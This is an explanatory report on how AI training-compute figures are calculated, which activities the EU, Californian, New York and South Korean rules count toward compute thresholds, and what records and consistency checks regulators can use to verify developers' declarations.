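# Verifying AI compute claims: who can check what, from which evidence, and how fast

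## What is a compute claim, and how is it calculated?

A compute claim is a statement about how much arithmetic went into an AI model, or how much a set of machines could perform. Some laws now impose duties based on such claims. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers normally supply the figures that trigger these duties.

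### Operations and speed

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip can perform each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At full speed, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so it would need about a thousand years to perform 10^25 FLOP.

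Developers therefore use clusters, which are thousands of chips joined by a fast network so that they can work on one model. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many multiplications at once. Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, the generation after the A100. Each H100 has a peak speed near 10^15 FLOP/s. By July 2024, the company xAI was running 100,000 H100s in Memphis. Both chip counts come from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares a title and an author with Heim and Koessler's paper.

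Compute is measured in FLOP, which are counted in two ways. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one instruction. Chip makers count that instruction as two FLOP when they state peak speeds, but some measuring software counts it as one, so mixing the two conventions causes an error of a factor of two.

### Where the computation goes

A model consists of parameters, numerical values that training adjusts, and a language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Computation goes into several activities:

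- Pre-training, in which the model works through trillions of tokens and learns to predict the next one. For most models so far this has been the largest item.
- Fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of pre-training.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.
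- Synthetic data generation, in which a model writes material for training.
- Experiments, including trial runs and failed ones that leave no trace in the final parameters.
- Use after release. Every answer to a user costs computation too, though it changes no parameters.

The share of training compute used after pre-training can change quickly. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning used around 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, which used about 20% of its training compute after pre-training. Erben and colleagues say they probably would not have predicted this a year earlier.

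Generating training data can also take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned from games against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, roughly 500 times less. A model can therefore fall above or below a legal threshold depending on which of these activities the law counts.

### Why regulators count computation

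A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, because the plan for a run contains all the necessary inputs. A company about to spend millions on chips will already have done this calculation. Test scores, by contrast, are available only once the model is finished, and user numbers only after it is released. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in a single number, so one threshold can replace two.

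Cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing time costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. They assume an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, and leave out salaries and experiments. A high threshold spares universities and small firms at least for a while, but Heim and Koessler cite a doubling every 2.1 years in the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning GPUs.

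The link to capability is weaker. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its prediction error. Lower error tends to go with better performance on useful tasks, and better performance with greater potential for harm, but each link is weaker than the one before. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and want thresholds to serve only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. In 2024, the researcher Sara Hooker went further, arguing that the relationship between compute and capability is becoming unpredictable because smaller models often outperform larger ones.

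Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability, but defenders of thresholds argue that the measure is still hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same algorithms gets a worse model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Heim and Koessler add that cloud providers, which rent out computing hardware, could check usage without seeing a developer's secrets. How far that holds depends on the claim they are checking.

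### Counting from the hardware

The hardware-based estimate starts with the machines. Take the number of chips (N), the seconds they ran (L) and the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s (H). Their product is the work the chips would have done without a pause. Real chips pause constantly, because they wait for data from memory, for results from other chips, or for a calculation that has to finish before the next can begin. Utilisation (U), the share of peak speed that the run achieved, corrects for the waiting:

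C = N × L × H × U

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines applies this to an unnamed language model, Model H, whose published documentation gives 370,000 hours of H100 time:

- 370,000 hours × 3,600 seconds = 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds, which is N × L;
- at 989 trillion FLOP/s, that makes 1.32 × 10^24 FLOP at peak speed;
- at 50% utilisation, about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. (The annex prints 6.5; the exact product is 6.59.)

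If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

The 50% is the Commission's assumption. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs in its rulebook, *Estimation*, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60%. At 30%, the same chip-hours yield only 4.0 × 10^23. Peak speed also needs to be chosen carefully, because a data sheet lists speeds for both 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and chips handle the 8-bit ones about twice as fast.

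Developers often calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations the model needs per token, then dividing by the cluster's peak speed. A hardware-based estimate that uses this figure already depends on the model's architecture, so its agreement with an architecture-based estimate is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates.

### Counting from the model

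The architecture-based estimate uses only the number of parameters (P) and the number of training tokens (D), so it doesn't depend on information about the chips. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the arithmetic.

For each token, the model first makes a prediction, in what engineers call the forward pass. Each parameter multiplies an incoming value, and the result goes into a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2P operations. Then comes the backward pass, which finds out how to correct the parameters. Each layer of the model requires two calculations here: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's input, so that the correction can travel back to the layer before. Each costs about as much as the forward pass, which makes 4P. The update of the parameters itself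 adds little, because developers usually make one update for a large batch of tokens. The total is 6P per token, and for the whole run:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The annex's Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The result is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10^25 threshold. D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. Model G in the same annex trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

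The factor of 6 applies when each token uses every parameter once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the sub-networks, so the parameter count P should include only the parameters each token uses. For a model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token, the full count would overstate compute by a factor of 15. If a developer freezes some parameters and trains the rest, the frozen ones require about four operations per token instead of six. For image models that apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, the formula understates compute because each parameter is used more than once.

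Long texts cause a different error, because the simple formula leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another. That compute grows with the length of the text, whatever the number of parameters. Texts of 131,000 tokens made up about 5% of Llama 3.1 405B's training, and the effect was small. Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count.

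The Commission limits the formula to models with significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of input tokens. Read literally, this excludes almost no models, because an input of 131,000 tokens gives a limit of about 11,000 parameters and the smallest model in the annex has 600 million. The condition should probably refer to the width of the model's layers, as it does in the 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues that the annex cites.

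The formula is least accurate for reinforcement learning. Writing an answer takes only forward passes, about 2P operations per token. Suppose a model writes ten answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best one. For each token in that answer, generation takes 20P operations and training takes 6P, so 6 × P × D gives less than a quarter of the total.

### Estimating and verifying

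Anyone with the inputs can do these multiplications in a minute, but the result is only an estimate, because the person has guessed the inputs or taken them as true. Verifying a compute claim means finding out whether the inputs are true and whether anything is missing. For Model A, a verifier would need evidence that the training data came to 3.3 trillion tokens and not twice that.

Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by uncertainty. A "confident" estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value in either direction, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. Its GPT-4 estimate is "speculative" because Epoch had to rely on secondhand reports about the hardware and training time. Epoch rates figures that developers report directly as "confident", reasoning that they leave little room for error. That is reasonable for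 a research database, but it assumes that the developer reported honestly.

Under the Commission's accuracy standard, developers may use any method to estimate compute if, in their own best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. They must also document their assumptions.

Verifiers cannot get an exact count of operations either. Erben and colleagues point out that software settings and the chip's instruction set affect the number of operations, so both formulas give approximations even when every input is correct. Profilers, which are programs that count a model's operations, are also inexact. Epoch AI found that they overcount, undercount and skip some operations.

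### Four claims and their proof

"This model used X FLOP" is the hardest claim to prove about a single run, because the evidence has to rule out both higher and lower figures. It also has to link the records to the model. For example, a cluster's logs may show that 10,000 chips were busy for two months without showing which model they were used to train.

To verify a claim that a model stayed below a compute threshold, a checker needs only an upper bound. Model H's chip-hours come to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP even at an impossible 100% utilisation, so the run was well under 10^25 whatever its real efficiency. The checker doesn't need the architecture or the training data, which developers guard closely, but does need a complete count of chip-hours. The declared hours may leave out fine-tuning on a second cluster, or the compute used to generate training material with a model run elsewhere.

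The claim "We ran no other large run" covers everything the developer did, so even perfect records of one run don't support it. Proving it would require a list of all the chips the developer owned or rented and an account of how each was used over time. Erben and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared runs as a separate problem, which begins with finding out who has access to enough hardware. They also note that a determined developer could split its work among several cloud providers, so that no single provider would have the full record.

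A claim that a cluster can do X operations per second is a claim about equipment, which an inspector can test by counting the chips and looking up their peak speed. Executive Order 14110 required reporting of clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s, and xAI's 100,000 H100s came to just under that at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s performs 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in about 29. It could spend that time answering users' questions instead of training a model, which is why Heim and Koessler treat capacity thresholds as a different kind of rule. Capacity multiplied by time still gives an upper limit on the compute of any training run that used only that cluster, and a regulator could use a register of large clusters to decide where to look for undeclared runs.

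## What do the rules count, and which records would settle each item?

One training run can have several correct compute totals because the rules count different activities. A verifier therefore has to settle which definition to use before checking the figure. The European definition is the most detailed. The American and South Korean laws set a higher threshold and give developers less guidance on what to count.

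### The European definition and its status

Article 51(2) of the AI Act, which is binding, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so systemic risk, if the "cumulative amount of computation" used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The article doesn't define "cumulative". Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, applies the word to activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create a duty by itself.

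The detail comes from guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025. They don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so in practice developers have to work with their definition.

The threshold is still 10^25, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on that date, postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems. It does not postpone those for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes. Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*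 (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. It can do so by delegated act, a rule it adopts itself without a new act of parliament. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 because they thought 10^25 would catch older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

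The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) may change too, and the Commission says this about their list of exclusions. In May 2026, the download page still offered the version of 18 July 2025.

The European Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as an indication that a model is general-purpose at all, provided that it can generate language, or images or video from text. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its smallest examples, research models from non-commercial groups, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

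For the European 10^23 test, a developer counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", while for the 10^25 test it counts cumulative compute. The same model can therefore have two correct totals, and a published figure is hard to use unless the developer says which one it is.

### What goes into the cumulative count

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It declined to write an exhaustive list because training methods change too fast. It does name several items that belong in the total:

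- Training itself, meaning all compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters, whether in pre-training or later.
- Private synthetic data. If the public has no access to the data, the developer counts the forward passes that generated it, including those for samples it threw away. In the Commission's example, a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed them to find the 10.
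- Merged or inherited weights (another word for parameters). A developer that combines several models, or starts from the parameters of an existing one, adds the compute that went into training them.

A developer may leave out:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to distinguish from other public material;
- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses;
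- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments in generating data;
- training of the parent model in distillation, a technique in which one model learns from the outputs of another;
- training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- recomputation.

Recomputation can add a third to the operations used to train the same model. During the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results that are used in the backward pass. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them requires an additional forward pass for each token, which adds 2P operations to the usual 6P.

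### Cases near the edge

Several exclusions depend on why the developer ran a computation or what happened to the result. For example, if a developer rejects 90 of 100 samples, all 100 count, but none do if it rejects them all and abandons the attempt. If a team runs the same generation program three times, improves the instructions each time, and keeps samples only from the last run, the guidelines don't settle whether the first two runs are discarded data or failed experiments.

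The exclusion for public data doesn't depend on who made the data or when it became public. Read literally, it would let a developer release its own synthetic dataset and stop counting the compute used to generate it, even though the model would be the same. The Commission could reasonably respond that its stated reason for the exclusion is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data, and a developer knows which data it generated itself. But the text doesn't rule out the literal reading.

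The guidelines explicitly exclude the compute used to train a parent model for distillation or a reward model, but not the compute used to run either one. Running the parent to produce private training data looks like synthetic data generation, which counts. The developer also has to run the reward model on every answer that needs a score, and those forward passes probably count under the general rule because they contribute to the capabilities of the model being trained.

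The count can also continue after release. The Commission treats later development by the same developer as part of the same model's life, and expects developers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout. A model released at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross the threshold with its next large update. Recital 111, however, refers to activities before deployment, which suggests that the total is final on release day.

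A separate test applies when another company modifies a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, that company takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. The overview also gives fixed thresholds of a third of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for those with systemic risk. Measuring a modification against the original model's training compute requires the original developer's total, which the modifying company may not have.

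The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 32-bit one. Erben and colleagues agree with this approach because, for a given number of training operations, changing the precision changes a model's capability only slightly.

They handle more radical designs such as BitNet less well. BitNet replaces most multiplications with operations that use much less energy, and they suggest that the count per parameter and token could fall from 6 operations to as little as 0.16. But they get that number by dividing 6 by the saving in energy, and using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations. Their own general advice, to calculate the operations actually performed, is a better guide.

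### The alternative in the JRC study

The experts who worked on the Joint Research Centre's study also gave the Commission input on its guidelines, but their study draws the line elsewhere. Erben and colleagues start from computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final model. In doubtful cases they ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
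2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

Computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question matters for methods in which a model learns from its own output. For example, AlphaGo Zero's games against itself count because they suited the program at that point in its training and would have been much less useful for training another program. The answers a language model generates during reinforcement learning count for the same reason.

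For a stock of synthetic text written by an existing model, the answer to both questions is no. Any developer could train on it, just as any developer could train on a book. Erben and colleagues therefore count the compute used to train on it but not the compute used to generate it. They also leave out generation because it is hard to tell from a dataset which parts are synthetic or which model wrote them, and because they don't want to treat a company that generates its data differently from one that buys it.

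Erben and colleagues recommend excluding synthetic data generation, but they acknowledge that this is in tension with Recital 111 of the Act, which names it. Such a rule may be sensible policy, but it is difficult to call it an interpretation of a recital that includes synthetic data generation.

The study's rule is usually narrower than the Commission's, but not always. Some image generators train against a second model, which learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. Erben and colleagues count the training of both models, while the Commission's exclusion for auxiliary models could leave one of them out.

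The counts differ most for combined models. If a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission's rule on inherited weights points to a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because they argue that joining models mostly reuses the models' existing abilities. They admit that a developer could exploit this by attaching many slightly smaller models to a large one.

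When a model is merged from versions that began as copies of the same base, the rules count the base's compute once and add the compute used to specialise each version. A base of 6.0 and two versions that each added 1.0 would total 8.0, not 14.0.

Erben and colleagues would also exempt operations that together use less than 20% of total training compute from detailed tracking, unless the authority asked for it. In one of their examples, the Allen Institute for AI trained its model Tülu 405B to prefer better answers. That step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with some 4 × 10^25 for the original model, which is too little to need a careful record when deciding whether the model exceeds the compute threshold.

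The allowance can do more harm near the threshold. A developer whose model has a true total of 12.0 × 10^24 could leave out 2.3 × 10^24 and report 9.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Erben and colleagues accept this kind of error because they see thresholds as a way to distinguish orders of magnitude. That works for most models, but this developer has a strong reason to use the allowance.

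### One run, four totals

To illustrate the differences, suppose a developer trains a language model and records all the project's compute in units of 10^24 FLOP. An existing model generated the synthetic data, which another developer could reuse. A tenth of the compute used to generate the data produced the samples that the developer kept.

| Activity | Compute performed | EU cumulative count | Parameter-update count |
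|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Post-training | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Private synthetic data, samples kept | 0.15 | 0.15 | – |
| Private synthetic data, samples discarded | 1.35 | 1.35 | – |
| Recomputation | 2.0 | – | – |
| Evaluations | 0.5 | – | – |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 | – | – |
| **Total** | **16.0** | **10.5** | **9.0** |

The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The model is over it under the Commission's guidelines, at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but under it by the rule in the JRC study, at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that counted only the synthetic samples it kept would get 9.15 × 10^24 FLOP and conclude that it had nothing to notify, which would be wrong under the guidelines.

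Post-training here includes the answers that the model wrote during reinforcement learning. Recomputation could have reached 3.0, a third of the 9.0 spent on training passes, so the developer evidently recalculated some intermediate results and stored the rest. The architecture-based formula leaves out recomputation. The hardware-based formula also leaves it out when its utilisation figure comes from the tokens processed, because repeating a calculation doesn't process more tokens.

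Small changes in the facts can move a count across the threshold in either direction. If the developer published the synthetic data and the Commission read its exclusion literally, the European count would fall from 10.5 to 9.0. If the developer instead persuaded the Commission that the discarded samples were a failed experiment, the count would fall to 9.15. If the model had generated the synthetic data itself during training, in a form tailored to what it could do at that stage, Erben and colleagues would also count the 1.5 used to generate it, and their total would rise to 10.5.

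All these totals assume perfect measurement. The gap between 9.0 and 10.5 is smaller than the 30% error the Commission allows in an estimate, so in this range a disagreement over definitions can look like a measurement error.

### The laws that use 10^26

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are foundation models (models trained on broad data for use in many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Compute counts toward this threshold if the developer uses it for the original training run or for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification of an earlier foundation model. A company that has started training and intends to use that much compute is already a frontier developer.

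The words "integer or floating-point" include work that the European threshold, read strictly, would miss. Some chips can compute with whole numbers instead of decimals, and the European threshold counts floating-point operations.

SB 53 also has a revenue test. Every frontier developer has some duties, such as publishing information about new models and reporting critical safety incidents. Heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with revenues of $400 million and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer, but not a large one.

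New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required a model to exceed both the 10^26 threshold and $100 million in compute costs. It calculated those costs for the final training run at average published cloud computing prices, so that a company with its own cheap hardware would get no advantage. The amended act drops the cost test and largely follows California, with a threshold of 10^26 operations and the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers.

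South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on AI systems based on the cumulative computation used to train them. A presidential decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions on how advanced the technology is and how serious its effects could be, so compute alone doesn't trigger the duties.

The decree uses revenue for a different purpose, to help decide which foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea. A company must appoint one if its total revenue exceeds 1 trillion won, its sales of AI services exceed 10 billion won, or it has more than a million daily users in the country, regardless of how it trained its models.

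Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a compute threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The order did not list what counted toward the total.

Its separate test for computing clusters required a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, machines in a single data centre, and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second connecting them. A company could apply this test without deciding what the computation was for.

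### Where the 10^26 wording runs out

Scaling the example up by ten makes it useful for these laws. The numbers in the table stay the same, but each unit is now 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold of 10.0 stands for 10^26 FLOP.

California's text clearly covers pre-training and post-training, which total 9.0, below the threshold. It doesn't explicitly address recomputation, but recomputation happens during the training run, on the same chips, and the statute refers to the computing power used for training. If recomputation counts, the total is 11.0 and the model is a frontier model. The statute doesn't mention synthetic data either. Adding only synthetic data to the 9.0 gives 10.5, and adding both gives 12.5.

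Evaluations and failed experiments are easier to exclude. The phrase "original training run" suggests one run, so abandoned attempts probably don't count. An abandoned run would be harder to exclude if its parameters became the starting point for the final model.

A developer could therefore read the statute carefully and count 9.0, while the state's attorney general, who enforces it, could count 11.0 from the same logs. The Commission's guidelines would support the developer on recomputation, but they have no authority in California. New York's amended act takes much the same approach and raises the same questions.

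The South Korean term "cumulative" is closer to the European one, and a regulator could reasonably borrow the European list and reach 10.5. But the European guidelines don't apply to the South Korean law just because both laws use the same word. The revoked American order was even less specific, and almost any total from 9.0 to 12.5 would have fit its wording.

New York's abandoned cost test could have excluded the model from the law even if it passed the compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, the total of 11.0 × 10^25 FLOP that includes recomputation would have cost roughly $77 million, too little to meet the test.

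### From items to records

Hardware records come closest to the 16.0 in the example. They capture computation whatever the technique, but Erben and colleagues point out that they can't show where specific operations went. Getting from 16.0 to 10.5 requires records of which job trained the final model, which generated its data, and which a team abandoned.

Erben and colleagues want developers to record the cluster used in each training phase, the training time, the measured utilisation, the method and assumptions behind the estimate, and the architecture, including the number of parameters active for each token. These records cover the main training phases well. Logs of chip use should span the whole run and any other phase that could consume significant compute. If two jobs share a chip, its utilisation figure doesn't separate them, so the developer also needs records from the software that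 scheduled them.

Some of the evidence lies outside the company. A developer may buy a finished dataset, or generate synthetic data over the internet with another firm's model, running on chips the developer never sees. The Commission's wording covers private synthetic data regardless of who produced it, so the count can depend on a supplier's logs. If the developer starts from an existing model's weights, the count can also depend on records held by whoever trained that model.

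The table lists the records that would settle each item if they were complete and accurate. It also covers items the rules exclude, because a developer that subtracts 3.0 for failed experiments needs evidence for the subtraction.

| Item | Treatment | Record that would settle it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted under all the laws | Chip-hours and utilisation for the whole run; active parameters; tokens processed, including repeats | Developer; the cloud provider also has chip-hours for rented machines |
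| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted in the EU and California | Logs of every later training job, with the number and length of answers generated | Developer, or a contractor that did the work |
| Private synthetic data | Counted in the EU; excluded by the JRC study if reusable | Generation logs covering kept and discarded samples, and the model that wrote them | Developer, data supplier, or the company whose model wrote the data |
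| Synthetic data claimed as public | Excluded in the EU | The published dataset, its release date, and a match with the training data | The dataset is open to anyone; the developer holds the training data |
| Merged or inherited weights | Counted in the EU | The history of saved model versions, and a compute figure for each source model | Developer and the developers of the source models |
| Recomputation | Excluded in the EU; no explicit rule in California | Training software settings and a detailed trace of the operations in a typical step | Developer |
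| Evaluations and red-teaming | Excluded in the EU | Job records linked to test reports, showing that the results did not become training data | Developer and any outside testers |
| Failed experiments | Excluded in the EU | Experiment logs, plus model and data histories showing that nothing entered the final model | Developer |
| Training of distillation parents and reward models | Excluded in the EU | Separate training logs for each such model | Developer, or the company that owns the parent model |
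| Compute used in another company's modification | Tested against a third of the original compute in the EU | Logs of the modification and the original model's total | Modifying company and original developer |
| Cluster capacity | Separate test in the revoked US order | Chip inventory, purchase records, data sheets and network plans | Cluster owner, data-centre operator and chip seller |
| Revenue | Company test in California and New York; used for representatives in South Korea | Group accounts for the relevant year | Company, its auditor and tax authorities |
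| Training cost | Test in New York's 2025 text only | Chip-hours for the final run and published cloud prices at its start | Developer has the hours; the prices are public |

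## What can a regulator check from the developer's own declaration?

With only a developer's declaration, a regulator can check whether the figures agree with one another and look normal for a large training run, but not whether they are true. The check still catches careless errors and crude understatement, because a developer that wants to hide compute has to change several figures consistently.

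Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, a developer that notifies the Commission must supply "the information necessary to demonstrate" that its model meets or will meet the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that this information should include forecasts of the figures they want developers to record during training. They would add the number format for each phase, the dataset size, the expected hardware failure rate, the shortest and longest planned durations, and a timeline with milestones.

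One proposal would have developers notify the regulator just before pre-training, once they have committed the chips. Chip utilisation and the length of the run are still forecasts at that point, so the regulator would have to ask again after the run to get measured values.

### How the concordance check works

A concordance check compares independent estimates of the same run. Erben and colleagues describe it as highly feasible, since the Commission can already demand the information it requires. It would work like this:

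1. The developer reports two totals, a hardware-based estimate and an architecture-based estimate.
2. The regulator compares them. If they differ by more than a factor of 10, or conflict with other information from the developer, Erben and colleagues would treat this as evidence of non-compliance.
3. For a closer look, the regulator asks for the inputs: chips, hours, peak speed and utilisation for one estimate, active parameters and tokens for the other. It repeats both calculations.
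4. The regulator makes a third estimate by a method the developer didn't use, for example by working out chip-hours from the electricity that training consumed.

The third step allows some simple tests. Dividing chip-hours by the number of chips gives the length of the run, which should fit the declared dates. Most of the largest runs take two to four months. The peak speed should match the chip's data sheet for the number format the developer used.

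A regulator probably shouldn't ask for the logs of every chip at this stage. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and the records become unwieldy. Erben and colleagues would accept averages for how many chips took part, how well the run used them and how long it lasted. That makes the declaration manageable, but the regulator sees only the developer's summary of its logs.

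Dual reporting for a concordance check also requires the developer to disclose the model's architecture and the size of its training data, which a hardware-based estimate alone would not require. Erben and colleagues generally prefer hardware-based estimates for regulation, partly because they reveal less about a model's design. The Commission must keep such information confidential, but a developer may still worry about leaks.

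### How far honest estimates can differ

When developers publish everything needed for both estimates, the results are usually close. Erben and colleagues report that 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's database differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work that found differences of up to a factor of 2, even when researchers had to guess some inputs.

A gap of a factor of 2 is therefore not a sign of fraud, and a factor of 10 is implausible. Erben and colleagues don't classify the gaps in between. A regulator that found a factor of 4 would have grounds to ask for an explanation, but the study gives no rule for judging whether the explanation is adequate.

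When two honest estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold, someone has to decide which figure counts. Erben and colleagues recommend the harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two estimates divided by their sum. It is closer to the smaller estimate than the ordinary average is. For estimates of 8.0 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, above the European threshold, but the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just below it. These estimates would pass the check because they differ only by a factor of 1.6, yet the choice of average would decide whether the model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

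### Agreement that proves nothing

Two estimates can agree because one is calculated from the other. If utilisation is calculated from the tokens processed, it equals (6 × P × D) / (N × L × H). The hardware-based formula multiplies this by chips, hours and peak speed, which cancel out and leave 6 × P × D. The two totals therefore match exactly, even if the developer invented the number of chips.

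A regulator can avoid this problem by ignoring the declared utilisation and calculating the value that the other inputs imply. A value outside the usual range of 20–60% needs explaining. This test is more useful than comparing two totals, but it is still loose. If a developer's run achieved 60% and the developer left out two-thirds of its training tokens, the implied utilisation would fall to 20%, still within the usual range.

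A developer can also falsify its token count and chip-hours together. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 12.6 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. If the developer instead declares 6 trillion tokens and 5.1 million hours, both formulas give 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the implied utilisation is still 40%, and the model appears to be safely below the threshold. If the developer reduces its energy figure by the same proportion, the third estimate agrees too.

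Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect fraudulent reporting, because direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware. Comparing declarations from several developers could help a little, for instance if one claimed far fewer chip-hours than others did for a similar model. But it wouldn't expose a false declaration whose figures were all ordinary.

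### Electricity as a third estimate

The energy-based estimate starts with the electricity used during training. The regulator can divide this by the power each chip draws to get chip-hours, then multiply by peak speed and utilisation as before. Developers must already document the "known or estimated energy consumption" of their models under Annex XI of the AI Act, which lists what technical documentation must contain.

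A reported energy figure is useful only if the regulator knows what it covers. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, because it also contains processors, fans and other equipment. Suppose a developer reports that a run used 30 million kilowatt-hours. That corresponds to about 43 million chip-hours if the figure covers only the chips, but fewer than 24 million if it covers whole servers. The number would be lower still if the figure also included cooling for the building. Erben and colleagues therefore say that the data would have to be sufficiently granular.

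The declared energy use can check the declared chip-hours only if it was metered. Annex XI of the EU AI Act allows a developer that doesn't know its energy consumption to estimate it from the computing resources it used. The estimate is then the declared chip-hours multiplied by an assumed power per chip, so dividing it by that power gives the declared chip-hours again, whether or not they are correct.

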